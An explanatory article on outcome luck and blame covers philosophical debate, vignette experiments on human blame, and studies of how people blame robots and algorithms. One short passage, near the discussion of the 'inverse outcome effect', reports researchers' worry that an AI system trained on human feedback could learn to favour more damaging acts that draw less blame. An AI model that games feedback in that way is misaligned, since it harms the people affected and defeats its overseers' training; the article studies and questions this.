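# How good or bad outcomes change the blame given to AI systems and their human operators

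## What is outcome luck, and how do researchers measure blame?

Outcome luck is the part of a result that the decision-maker did not control. Two people can take the same risk with the same information and care, and only one of them hurts somebody. Philosophers call this resultant moral luck and have debated it in its modern form since 1976. Psychologists began measuring its influence on blame even earlier, mostly by asking people to judge short stories about accidents. A few researchers have now put AI systems into such stories to test whether people blame a machine for bad luck as they do a person, and how this affects the blame given to the human who worked with it.

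In a hypothetical example, a hospital pharmacy uses an AI agent, software that plans and carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agent requests permission to update the dosing software now instead of waiting for the weekend, and its request gives a 5% chance of damage to patients' dosing records. The operator on duty reads the request and approves it. In the harm version of the story, the update damages a record and a patient receives an overdose, while in the no-harm version the update causes no problems.

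The human operator is the person who uses, supervises or approves the actions of an AI system, not the developer that built it or the organisation that deploys it. The operator did and knew the same things in both versions. The ex ante risk, meaning the probability and size of harm as one could judge it before knowing the result, is also the same. If investigators learned of the no-harm version, they would class it as a near miss, an event in which a risky act or failure could have caused serious harm but did not.

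### The puzzle of moral luck

Many people feel that the operator whose patient took an overdose is more to blame than the operator in the no-harm version, even though both approved the same request and only chance made the outcomes differ. This feeling conflicts with the Control Principle, which seems obvious to many people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines it as the principle that a person is open to moral assessment only to the extent that what is being assessed depends on factors within that person's control. Two people who differ only in matters outside their control therefore deserve the same assessment, which implies that the two operators are equally to blame.

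In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) argued that this feeling runs through ordinary morality. A truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked will reproach himself only slightly if no child runs into the road. If he hits and kills a child, he will blame himself for the death, although the neglect was the same and he had no control over where the child ran. The harsher verdict isn't just shock, because someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, before reaching the bathroom, that the verdict will depend on whether the baby has drowned. Nagel also denied that a person could decide so well on the evidence that he would be beyond reproach whatever happened, because "how things turn out determines what he has done".

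The puzzle arises only if someone was at least partly at fault. A driver who was wholly careful will feel terrible about the child, but he has nothing to blame himself for. So it matters whether approving the update was a fault. If waiting for the weekend would have had no downside, accepting a 5% chance of damaged dosing records was careless. If the old software was itself endangering patients, approving the update may have been the best option, and the overdose would then be a misfortune.

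Everyday judgment often breaks the Control Principle, but Nagel argued that a few counterexamples can't refute it because it isn't just a generalisation. He observed that each time we learn of a new way in which someone lacked control, we again feel that it matters. He extended this point from luck in results to luck in circumstances, character and the causes that precede a choice, which left almost nothing for which anyone could be held responsible. The experiments on blame mostly concern luck in results, where the problem is most tractable.

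Bernard Williams's paper prompted Nagel's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* recounts Williams's story of a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art. Williams thought that whether this choice was rationally justified depends partly on how it turns out. On this view, either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck, or it is not the supreme kind of value.

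One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Michael Zimmerman among others, distinguishes being responsible for more things from being more responsible. The operator in the harm version is responsible for an overdose and the operator in the no-harm version is responsible for no injury, but the two may be equally blameworthy. I find this distinction the most useful one for interpreting the experiments, because a participant who gives the unlucky operator a higher score may mean only that the operator is to blame for more things.

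### Eight questions about one event

Studies often mix up questions that have different answers, and the word "responsible" is a frequent cause. Malle (2021) points out in *Moral Judgments* that it can mean causing something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions, or deserving blame, and that moral psychologists have almost entirely abandoned it as a measure. For the pharmacy, at least eight questions need separate answers.

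| Question | In the pharmacy case | Should the answer differ between the two versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Did the approved update lead to an injury? | Yes, since only the harm version contains an injury |
| Decision | Who made the choice, the operator or the agent? | No |
| Intention | Did either of them mean to damage the records? | No |
| Knowledge | Did the operator know of the risk? | No, the request gave 5% in both |
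| Wrongness | How bad was the act of approving? | No, if the Control Principle holds |
| Blame | How much fault does the operator bear? | Disputed |
| Punishment | What penalty does the operator deserve? | Disputed |
| Compensation | Who should pay for the loss? | Yes, since without harm there is no loss |

An outcome effect is a difference in judgment between two cases that differ only in how things turned out. It is called an outcome bias only when it counts as an error, because the result is no evidence about the quality of the decision. For example, it is not a mistake to award compensation only in the harm version, but it is a mistake to conclude from the overdose that the operator must have known of a bigger risk.

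Two other terms describe ways a result can affect answers to what look like questions of fact. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more likely or more foreseeable once it has happened, so that after the overdose, 5% seems far too low. The side-effect effect, or Knobe effect after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, concerns intention. *Mental states*, a review of moral judgment by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), summarises Knobe's studies, in which people called a foreseen side effect intentional when it harmed the environment and unintentional when it helped. Luck plays no part in this, since the side effect occurs either way, but the finding suggests that answers about intention may partly reflect moral disapproval.

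People's moral judgments also depend on which question they are asked. Malle took 100 random uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English and found only one that arguably described something unintentional. People reserve the phrase for deliberate violations, but they readily blame someone for an accident. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that judgments of wrongness rest mainly on what the person believed and wanted, while blame and punishment also depend on whether the person caused harm. Later work has mostly confirmed this for punishment, but whether blame follows the same pattern remains uncertain. Wording may be part of the reason, since Cushman asked about "blame", while several researchers who found weaker outcome effects asked how "blameworthy" the person was.

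*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2022) distinguishes negligence from recklessness, following the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. A person is negligent if they fail to notice a substantial risk they should have noticed, and reckless if they notice such a risk and take it without justification. The pharmacy operator read the figure, so the charge could only be recklessness. If the request had left out the risk and the operator had approved it without asking, the charge would be negligence.

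### How a vignette experiment works

Nearly all the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read short stories that differ in one controlled detail and then rate the characters. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, used a version of Nagel's bath example. Anna fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to wait beside it, and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but finds her son standing where she left him. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong it was to leave the child, how blameworthy the mother was, how permissible her act was, and how much punishment she deserved.

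In a between-subjects design, each participant judges one version, while in a within-subjects design, each participant judges all of them. Kneer and Machery ran both and got results that seem to conflict. Among 196 people who each read about only one mother, those who read about Anna gave higher blame ratings and much higher punishment ratings. Among 95 people who read both stories, 87% gave the two mothers identical blame ratings, but only 64% gave them identical punishment ratings.

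In a between-subjects design, participants who read only about Anna have nothing to compare her with, and the child's drowning affects every rating. In a within-subjects design, participants read about both mothers, so they can see that only chance separates them and decide whether chance should count. This makes the within-subjects design the better guide to what people believe on reflection, though showing the stories side by side may also reveal the point of the study and push participants towards consistency. The between-subjects design is closer to daily life, where a jury or a newspaper reader sees the accident without a harmless version to compare it with.

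Researchers express the size of such differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. In a follow-up with the same stories, the average punishment rating was 4.60 for Anna and 3.15 for Beth. The standard deviation was about 1.9 points in each group, so the gap of 1.45 points gives a d of 0.76. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even when d is large, the two groups' ratings overlap considerably. Here, many people who read about Beth wanted more punishment than many who read about Anna.

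In the original pair of studies, the effect of outcome on blame fell from d = 0.39 between subjects to 0.24 within subjects, and the effect on punishment fell from 0.79 to 0.47. Kneer and Skoczeń found the same pattern with a story about a farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers, where d fell from 0.70 to 0.49 for blame and from 1.18 to 0.63 for punishment. They treat this shrinkage as a test for bias. If people drop a distinction once they see that it rests only on luck, the distinction was probably a mistake by their own standards. If they keep it, as many do for punishment, they may believe that results should count. The test is reasonable but not decisive because, as Kneer and Skoczeń concede, some biases may survive a direct comparison.

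Studies of AI need a more complex design because they compare two outcome effects, one for a person and one for a machine. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) used a story about a farm manager called Jarvis whose new fertiliser pollutes the groundwater. The story had twelve versions, which varied whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether a dry season turned it into a health disaster or heavy rain diluted it. Each of the 513 participants read one version, then rated wrongness and blame, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, wanted it and caused it intentionally. The key measure in such a study is the interaction, which is how much the effect of the outcome changes with the kind of agent. Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed the robot less when its risky act caused harm than when it did not, and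 they called this the inverse outcome effect.

Studies of this kind often report partial eta squared instead of d. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Values below about 0.06 count as small.

Kupfer and colleagues note that most experiments use simplified, easily interpreted material, while real wrongdoing is often ambiguous, especially about what the person had in mind. A researcher can write into a vignette that the operator read the 5% figure, but a hospital would have to establish this from logs and interviews, after everyone had heard about the overdose.

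### Whom people can blame

In the pharmacy case, four parties could be blamed: the AI agent, the operator who approved its request, the developer that built it, and the hospital that deployed it and decided how approvals should work. Stuart and Kneer list the funder, the inventor, the programmer, the operator and the robot. They describe the worry that with so many candidates, nobody may properly bear the blame, and victims will then feel cheated of justice. Philosophers call this absence of anyone who properly bears the blame a responsibility gap.

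What an experiment can detect depends on which parties participants rate. If they rate only the agent, a low score could mean that they blame the operator or the hospital instead, or that they think the overdose was nobody's fault. Separate ratings for each party help, but they need not add up to a fixed total, so participants can blame the agent more without blaming anyone else less.

Many philosophers would say that the agent is not a proper object of blame. Nagel observed that blaming a person is different from calling something bad, and that blame makes sense only for certain kinds of things. On that view, people can regret, repair or scrap the agent, but blaming it is a confusion. Stuart and Kneer accept that surveys cannot settle whether the view is right, but they answer that blame is a social practice, and that a widespread habit of blaming machines would acquire moral and legal weight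 even if it rested on an error. Designers also need to know how people will react to their systems. Corporations offer a precedent, since people already treat them as able to act, intend and deserve blame without supposing that they have human minds.

Stuart and Kneer expect companies to want to shift responsibility onto their machines. This also gives people who think it is senseless to blame software a particular reason to find out when the public does it, since the hospital and the developer may benefit from that mistake.

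## Why is a person blamed more when the same act ends badly?

Researchers need to know how people judge an unlucky person before they can tell whether people judge an unlucky AI system differently. When a risky act ends badly, people think worse of the decision behind it, blame the person more and, above all, want more punishment. Psychologists agree on this but dispute whether people are making a mistake.

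### Rating the decision

A bad result is often reasonable evidence of a bad decision, because the person who decided usually knew things that the judge does not. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle exploded has reason to suspect that somebody chose badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tried to remove this reason for judging a decision by its result. They gave participants everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, so that the result would provide no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

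Twenty students were asked to judge the quality of the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, rating each from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The average rating of this decision was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

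Each student rated a successful and a failed version of the same case, spaced well apart in the questionnaire. They gave both versions equal ratings in 46% of the matched pairs, often because they remembered their earlier answer. When the ratings differed, students rated the success higher nearly five times as often as the failure. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said it should not, and one was unsure. Four of the eight insisted that they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

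Participants may still have suspected that a physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey turned to bets on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, although the result of one spin gives no new information about a fair wheel's odds. They also rated a man who had taken the certain $200 lower if the gamble would have paid off.

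In the last experiment, the more sensible decision had the worse result. Students read about a classmate who would draw cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to a deck that was half red. Switching makes more sense after a loss, which suggests that the first deck is short of red cards, than after a win. But when the classmate lost both draws, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate decide for them and only 3 became more willing. When the classmate won both, 13 became more willing and 1 less.

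Baron and Hershey thought that people overextend a good rule of thumb, that bad results tend to come from bad decisions. They also tested the idea that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating, and got mixed results. Some participants treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

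Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass story with 692 people in a preregistered study, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Each participant read one version and could continue only after correctly answering questions about it, including one on the 8% death rate. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was d = 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. The effects for the same pairs of cases in the 1988 data were 0.53 and 0.21, but those students judged both versions, so the figures are not directly comparable.

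Participants rated the physician's and the patient's decisions about equally after a success, but after a failure they rated the physician's lower, at 0.45 against 0.90. So bad luck lowered ratings more for the person who decided on someone else's behalf, as operators of systems that affect other people usually do. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap came from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

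The replication reversed one of the original findings. When participants were asked whether they should take the outcome into account, the average answer in every condition was between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said that the outcome probably or definitely should not count. They still rated the successful decision higher (d = 0.64), but the group was small and the size of the effect is uncertain (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08).

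If most people think results should count, they are not breaking their own rule by counting them. But participants were asked about this right after giving their rating, when they had a judgment to defend. The question was also vague, since "taking the outcome into account" could mean weighing the possible outcomes, as any good decision-maker does. Kneer and Machery more precisely described two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, one of whom gets a very bad outcome purely by chance. Of 320 participants, 83% agreed that the two were equally blameworthy, and 64% agreed that they deserved equal punishment. These participants had just compared two such people in a story, but about three quarters of 121 others who had not done so still said that the blame should be equal.

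### Judging one person or comparing two

Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of a decision and avoided words like "responsible", because it can be sensible to hold people responsible for results. Their question therefore didn't test whether blame itself depends on luck. Kneer and Machery tested this with stories about Anna, whose son drowns in the bath, and Beth, whose son does not. They repeated the experiment with a toymaker who doesn't test paint bought from a supplier that once had a lead problem. In one version three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other the paint contains no lead. The table also includes Kneer and Skoczeń's story about a farmer who skips her usual flood protection. It gives the outcome effect (Cohen's d) when participants read about one person and when they read about both.

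| Story | Blame, one person | Blame, both | Punishment, one person | Punishment, both | Same blame for both | Same punishment for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 87% | 64% |
| Toymaker | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 83% | 55% |
| Flood | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.18 | 0.63 | over 60% | 49% |

The last two columns show how many participants rated the lucky and unlucky person identically. The claim that moral luck nearly disappears when people compare the cases is based on these figures. For blame, that is true of most participants but not of the averages. In the toymaker story, 83% of participants blamed the two men equally, but the average effect on blame hardly shrank, from 0.33 to 0.30, because the other 17% gave the men sufficiently different ratings.

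Kneer and Machery also asked 89 people outright whether Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth. Of these, 87% agreed, and 60% agreed completely. Only 52% agreed that the two mothers deserved the same punishment.

### From a bad result to more blame

Comparing the cases shows that most people don't believe luck should affect blame, but it still affects their judgments when they see only one case. One explanation begins with hindsight bias. In an experiment that Baron and Hershey describe, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) told people how an episode had ended and asked them to estimate the odds that others, who did not know the ending, would give. They overestimated the odds others would give to what had actually happened. Later researchers found similar effects in mock jurors.

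Kneer and Machery had 566 people each read about one of two mothers, Anna or Beth. Only Anna's story ended in a drowning. Those who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for those who read about Beth. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely (5.7 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale). The drowning changed people's view of what Anna should have realised, which is a matter of negligence, but barely changed their view of what she did realise.

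Kneer and Skoczeń examined the steps in more detail, using a story about a farmer, Ms Russel, who houses her strawberry pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes there will be no flood this year and goes without protection. In the neutral version, the river stays low. In the bad version, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and two children. In experiment 1, 169 participants each read one version and answered two questions about probability: how likely a flood was from an objective point of view, and whether Ms Russel had good reasons to believe there would be none.

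The flood shifted the answers to every question. The effect was d = 0.66 on objective probability, 0.78 on Ms Russel's reasons, 0.61 on negligence and 0.33 on recklessness, along with 0.70 on blame and 1.18 on punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. For blame, the best-fitting chain was as follows:

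1. The flood happens.
2. Participants conclude that Ms Russel had weaker grounds for expecting a dry year.
3. They infer that she should have noticed a substantial risk, and so was negligent.
4. They blame her more.

After the analysis accounted for steps 2 and 3, the remaining link between the flood and blame was too small to distinguish from zero. Steps 3 and 4 are reasonable on their own, since a person who overlooks a larger risk is more to blame. Any error would be in the move from step 1 to step 2.

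In experiment 2, 84 people read about Ms Russel and a luckier farmer, Ms Miller, side by side. About 80% now gave the two farmers probabilities within five points of each other, which counted as the same because the sliding scale was hard to set exactly. A similar share rated them equally negligent. Kneer and Skoczeń concluded that people's concepts of probability and negligence don't depend on results, and then tested ways to keep outcomes from changing people's probability judgments.

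A mediation analysis cannot prove that the steps happen in this order. Participants in experiment 1 always rated probability before blame, so they may have kept their blame ratings consistent with their earlier answers. Kneer and Machery asked for the moral verdict first and found a similar pattern, but that order gives people a verdict to justify. The psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model predicts that people react to harm by blaming someone and only afterwards find the carelessness that would justify the blame. To separate the two accounts, researchers have to vary the carelessness themselves.

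### What readers assume about carelessness

Stories about accidents seldom describe how careful the person was. In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) argue that readers therefore assume the person was careless, and more careless the worse the accident. Their example is a story from Cushman's 2008 study, in which Jenny accidentally burns her partner's hand while welding in a sculpture class. Cushman didn't mention any precautions, so readers could reasonably assume she took none. Readers who seem to blame Jenny for the burn may be blaming her for this assumed carelessness.

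In one study, participants read about Peter Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs, and kills the person he finds in his daughter's room with either a gun or a baseball bat. The victim is either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who has used her keys to fetch some of her things. The 300 participants, most of them British, wanted on average two points more punishment on a ten-point scale when the victim was the boyfriend. They also rated Garmess as more negligent in that case, which accounted for 1.66 of the two points. Blame rose by 1.12 points, but participants who judged him equally negligent blamed him slightly less for killing the boyfriend than for killing the burglar.

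The story isn't a clean test of luck, though. The boyfriend had keys to the house, so a reader might reasonably think that Garmess should have allowed for visitors his daughter had invited. In that case, the victim's identity is evidence that Garmess was careless.

In a story by Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman, a driver called Cynthia steers through a large pile of leaves because her little brother asks her to. She hits either some sticks or two hidden children, who die instantly. In *They Should Have Known Better*, Nobes and Martin gave 343 people versions that described Cynthia as careful, negligent or reckless, or that didn't say how careful she was. Her carelessness explained 31% of the variation in blame ratings (partial eta squared), while the outcome explained 2%. When the story didn't say how careful she was, participants blamed her about as much as when it described her as negligent.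 This supports the idea that readers assume fault when a story doesn't mention it.

These results count against a pure version of Alicke's model, since people who only needed a pretext for blaming Cynthia would have paid less attention to how she drove. They also make the effect of luck on blame look modest. Nobes and colleagues cite a review by Jennifer Robbennolt (2000), which found an average correlation of only 0.17 between accident severity and blame.

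### Why punishment depends on the result itself

Punishment ratings in the same leaf-pile experiment followed a different pattern, with the outcome explaining 56% of the variation and carelessness only 15%. When Cynthia drove negligently or recklessly but hit only sticks, 5% of participants wanted her in jail for at least a few weeks. When she drove carefully but killed the children, 34% did. When she was careless and killed them, 80% did. Jail had majority support only when she was both at fault and caused harm.

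Kneer and Skoczeń found the same direct link. Perceptions of probability and negligence accounted for only about a third of the flood's effect on punishment, and the rest seemed to come directly from the deaths. About half the participants who read about both farmers still gave them different punishments. Kneer and Skoczeń therefore conclude that people's concept of punishment does depend on results. But they think people who see only one case give the outcome too much weight, because comparing the farmers nearly halved the effect.

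Cushman's two-process model offers a psychological explanation, in which one process responds to what the person believed and intended and the other to the harm the person caused. Cynthia meant no harm, so the first process tends to reduce the blame she receives, while the second adds blame in proportion to the damage. This would explain Cushman's finding that causing harm affects judgments of blame and punishment more than judgments of wrongness, although in later experiments judgments of blame were closer to those of wrongness. His original model also leaves out negligence.

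A two-process model doesn't explain why punishment should depend on harm. Martin and Cushman have suggested that punishment works as teaching, and that punishing people for accidental harm teaches them to take more care. This would explain why people punish accidents, but it explains less well why they let the lucky Cynthia go, since she needs the lesson just as much. One answer is that harm is easy to see, whereas carelessness that does no damage usually goes unnoticed.

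Punishment also has purposes other than judging how guilty someone is, such as deterring others. Baron and Hershey argued in 1988 that severe damage can be a rough sign of negligence, because it is hard to find out what a person knew, and that a rule tying penalties to damage sets a clear precedent. A community could have good reasons for such a rule and still accept that two people who took the same risk were equally at fault.

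### Error or reasonable inference?

Kneer and Machery call the effect of luck on blame a performance error that people would correct on reflection. They compare it to the sentence "The old man the boat", which sounds ungrammatical until the reader sees that "man" is the verb. Nobes and colleagues suggest that people may be sensibly updating their view of how careless someone was when they learn the result.

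Revising an estimate of risk after seeing the outcome makes sense when the risk was uncertain. Suppose an investigator in the pharmacy case has not seen the agent's request, and thinks it equally likely that the update carried a 5% or a 50% chance of damage. Before learning the result, the investigator should put the risk at 27.5%. If the update damages a record, the 50% figure becomes much more likely, and the estimate should rise to 46%. If nothing goes wrong, it should fall to 21%. These revisions are correct, so the investigator could fairly judge the operator more severely in the harm version. If the investigator has read the request and trusts its 5% estimate, the damage should change nothing. If the investigator doubts that estimate, the damage is some evidence that it was too low.

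Kneer and Machery reply that negligence depends on the risk at the time of the act, so a higher estimate made afterwards doesn't show greater negligence. Their definition is right, but their reply doesn't answer the argument because, in the calculation, the result is evidence about the risk at that time.

Kneer and Skoczeń's side-by-side test shows that most people don't think luck itself should matter, but it doesn't prove that their risk estimates were mistaken when they saw only one mother. A reader who sees Anna and Beth together, in what looks like the same situation, has the same evidence about both and should assign them the same risk. A careful reasoner would therefore rate the mothers differently when seeing only one of them and equally when seeing both, which is also the pattern that hindsight bias predicts.

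Participants rated unlucky decisions as worse even when they knew the odds. The bypass story gave the 8% figure and the roulette wheel was fair, so they could learn little or nothing from the result. Their ratings were therefore mistaken, unless results should count when judging a decision. The bath and flood stories gave no odds, so some of the higher risk estimates after a bad outcome may be reasonable. But learning from the outcome can hardly explain the whole increase, because most adults already have some idea of how dangerous it is to leave a toddler near a full bath, and one drowning is weak evidence about that risk.

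### Does the puzzle of moral luck survive?

Kneer and Machery argue from their results that if most people who compare the cases don't think the unlucky person is more to blame, there is no conflict with the Control Principle and no puzzle to resolve. Kneer and Skoczeń agree, and count about a quarter of their participants as a "puzzled minority".

In *Empirical vindication of moral luck*, the philosopher Victor Kumar approaches the puzzle through punishment instead. The conflict remains for punishment, since between a third and a half of the participants who compared two people punished the unlucky one differently. Kneer and Skoczeń object that Kumar fails to separate blame from punishment. They follow David Enoch and Andrei Marmor, who argue that the puzzle arises only for judgments purely about moral responsibility, and punishment also serves ends like deterrence. The objection works if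 those ends explain the whole difference in punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń think this is likely, but they did not ask participants why they punished the unlucky farmer more.

A survey also can't show that the majority is right, for example about whether Nagel's truck driver has reason to reproach himself more after killing a child. Kneer and Machery studied only luck in results, so even if they are right about blame, they haven't refuted Nagel's argument about luck in circumstances and character.

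## Is an AI system blamed more or less when its risky act causes harm?

People who read about someone taking a risk blame that person more when it ends badly, and want much more punishment. Studies that use similar stories about AI systems have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed a robot less when its risky act caused harm than when it caused none. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, concluded from dozens of experiments that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, harm should increase blame for a machine even more than for a person.

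The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because "outcome" means something different in each. Stuart and Kneer varied how the same act turned out, so their experiment isolates the effect of luck. Hidalgo and colleagues mostly compared different acts and measured how harmful people thought each one was.

### Blame for a robot that pollutes the groundwater

In Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser story, Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows or does not know that the fertiliser pollutes the groundwater. Many people nearby suffer serious health problems if the season is dry, but nobody falls ill if it is rainy.

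Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds. The remaining 513 participants rated wrongness and blame from 1 to 7.

Whether the robot, Jarvis, knew about the pollution mattered most, explaining 22% of the variation in blame (partial eta squared). The weather explained almost none overall, but it shifted blame in opposite directions for different parties. When Jarvis didn't know, participants blamed the employee and the company more after the dry season than after the rainy one, which is the usual outcome effect. When Jarvis did know, the weather did not significantly change how much they blamed either. Participants blamed Jarvis less after the dry season in both cases.

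The table gives p-values for three comparisons. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if no real difference exists. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

| Participants gave the robot less blame... | Robot knew | Robot did not know |
|---|---|---|
| after harm than after no harm | p = .047 | p = .078 |
| than the employee or company, after harm | p < .007 | p < .007 |
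| than the employee or company, after no harm | p < .039 | p = .098 |

The interaction between the weather and the kind of agent was small (partial eta squared of .040), but its p-value was below .001, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The evidence that harm lowers a robot's blame, in the top row of the table, is weaker. The 181 people who read about the robot were in four groups of about 45. With groups that small, p = .047 corresponds to a d of about 0.4, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.8.

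The two comparisons in the top row come from different participants and show effects in the same direction, and combining them gives a p-value of about .01. However, Stuart and Kneer had not predicted the effect. They had expected people to blame humans most, companies less and robots least, and they noticed the reversal among many other comparisons, which makes a fluke more likely. Their data support the claim that bad luck affects a robot's blame differently from a person's, but give much weaker support to the claim that it reduces a robot's blame, which the name "inverse outcome effect" implies.

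The preprint and the published paper describe the design differently. The published abstract mentions only the kind of agent and the outcome, which would make six versions of the story with about 85 readers each. The methods sections of both papers also count whether Jarvis knew, which makes twelve versions with only about 43 readers each. Stuart and Kneer list a fifth question in the preprint, on whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater intentionally, but omit it from the published paper. The preprint describes the robot as one "who can take his own decisions" and the published paper as one "which can make its own decisions", so it is unclear which wording participants read. The figures above are from the published paper, and the preprint has the same sample and p-values.

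Stuart and Kneer found a similar pattern when they asked whether Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater. Participants credited the knowing robot with less knowledge than the knowing employee after a dry season (p = .027), but not after a rainy season (p = .910). They also credited the robot with less knowledge after harm than after no harm (p = .053). Both versions of the paper label the last figure "blame" instead of "knowledge," almost certainly by mistake, since the passage is about knowledge and the figure for blame is .047.

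This suggests that people might blame the unlucky robot less because they think it knew less, even though they read in the story that it knew. The evidence is weak, though, because Stuart and Kneer found no significant interaction between agent and outcome in the overall analysis of knowledge. They also found none when they asked again on the next screen in four ways, including whether Jarvis merely "had information" about the pollution.

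### Why harm might lower a robot's blame

In the preprint, Stuart and Kneer offer three explanations:

- People may be trying to close a responsibility gap. When many people have fallen ill, someone has to answer for it, and a robot can't pay compensation or serve a sentence. Participants therefore play down the robot's guilt to keep the search for a responsible human open. When nobody has fallen ill, there is nothing to answer for, and they blame the robot freely.
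- Blame may be a way of teaching. After a lucky escape, people blame the robot so that it will act more carefully. After a disaster, they skip the robot and look for the human whose behaviour was the "real" cause, because that is the behaviour they want to change.
- Blame may be a way of making an example of someone. Publicly unplugging a guilty robot would not deter other robots, so people look for a human whose punishment would deter other humans.

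The published version keeps only the responsibility gap explanation. The deterrence explanation has a weakness, which Stuart and Kneer partly acknowledge. If people don't blame robots because punishing them deters nobody, they should also withhold blame when a robot's risky act happens to cause no harm.

All three explanations assume that after harm, people look for a human to blame instead of the robot. Stuart and Kneer did not test this, since participants rated only Jarvis and not Shill & Co. or whoever programmed the robot. The responsibility gap explanation also implies that when a risky act causes no harm, people blame a robot as much as a person. But participants blamed the knowing robot less than the knowing employee even when nobody fell ill (bottom row of the table). It would be more accurate to say that people generally blame a robot less than a person, and that the difference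 grows when there are victims.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether blame moves between a machine and the people around it. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Stuart and Kneer found that their 347 participants blamed a more sophisticated AI system more and its user less. In *Hazardous machinery* (2023), people blamed a more sophisticated military robot more for a civilian's death, but blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about as much either way. If blame for the machine can change without affecting blame for the humans, then a drop in the robot's blame is not evidence that Shill & Co. received more.

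The explanations make different predictions. If the story named a manager at Shill & Co. who had accepted responsibility for whatever the robot did, people would no longer need to search for a responsible human, so on the responsibility gap explanation the dry season should stop lowering the robot's blame. On the teaching explanation, people would have little reason to blame a robot that can't learn from criticism because its software is fixed, even when its risky act caused no harm.

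If the effect is real, Stuart and Kneer see a benefit in that companies would find it harder to use a robot as a scapegoat, because people would blame it less in exactly the cases where the company most wanted it blamed. They also see a risk for AI systems that learn from human feedback. If people criticise a system less when it does more damage, it could learn to choose acts that are more likely to do damage.

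The second worry applies only when a system must choose between two risky acts, since the one more likely to cause harm would draw less blame on average. A system that learned from these blame ratings would still learn to prefer safe acts to risky ones, because participants rated the knowing robot's blame above the midpoint of the scale, and a harmless act would presumably draw almost none.

### Judging machines by the harm they do

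Hidalgo and colleagues wrote more than 80 short scenarios and asked nearly 6,000 people in the United States to judge them. Each scenario had a human version and a machine version, and 150 to 200 people read each. One involved an excavator that digs through an unmarked grave, and others involved biased hiring, plagiarised song lyrics and car accidents.

Some of their scenarios did vary luck. In one, a tsunami approaches a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Different participants read that the decision-maker took the certain option, gambled and saved everyone, or gambled and failed, and many people died. Both options had the same expected number of survivors, and nobody could control whether the gamble succeeded. The team got similar results with a forest fire and a hurricane.

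When the gamble failed, participants judged the algorithm's decision more harmful and less moral than the politician's. On average, they rated the politician's failed gamble closer to right than wrong, and the algorithm's closer to wrong. They also judged the politician's decision more moral when the gamble succeeded, but judged the two almost equally when the decision-maker saved half the town. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see a politician who tries to save everyone as a moral agent doing the right thing, even if the attempt fails, but see an algorithm that fails as a defective system.

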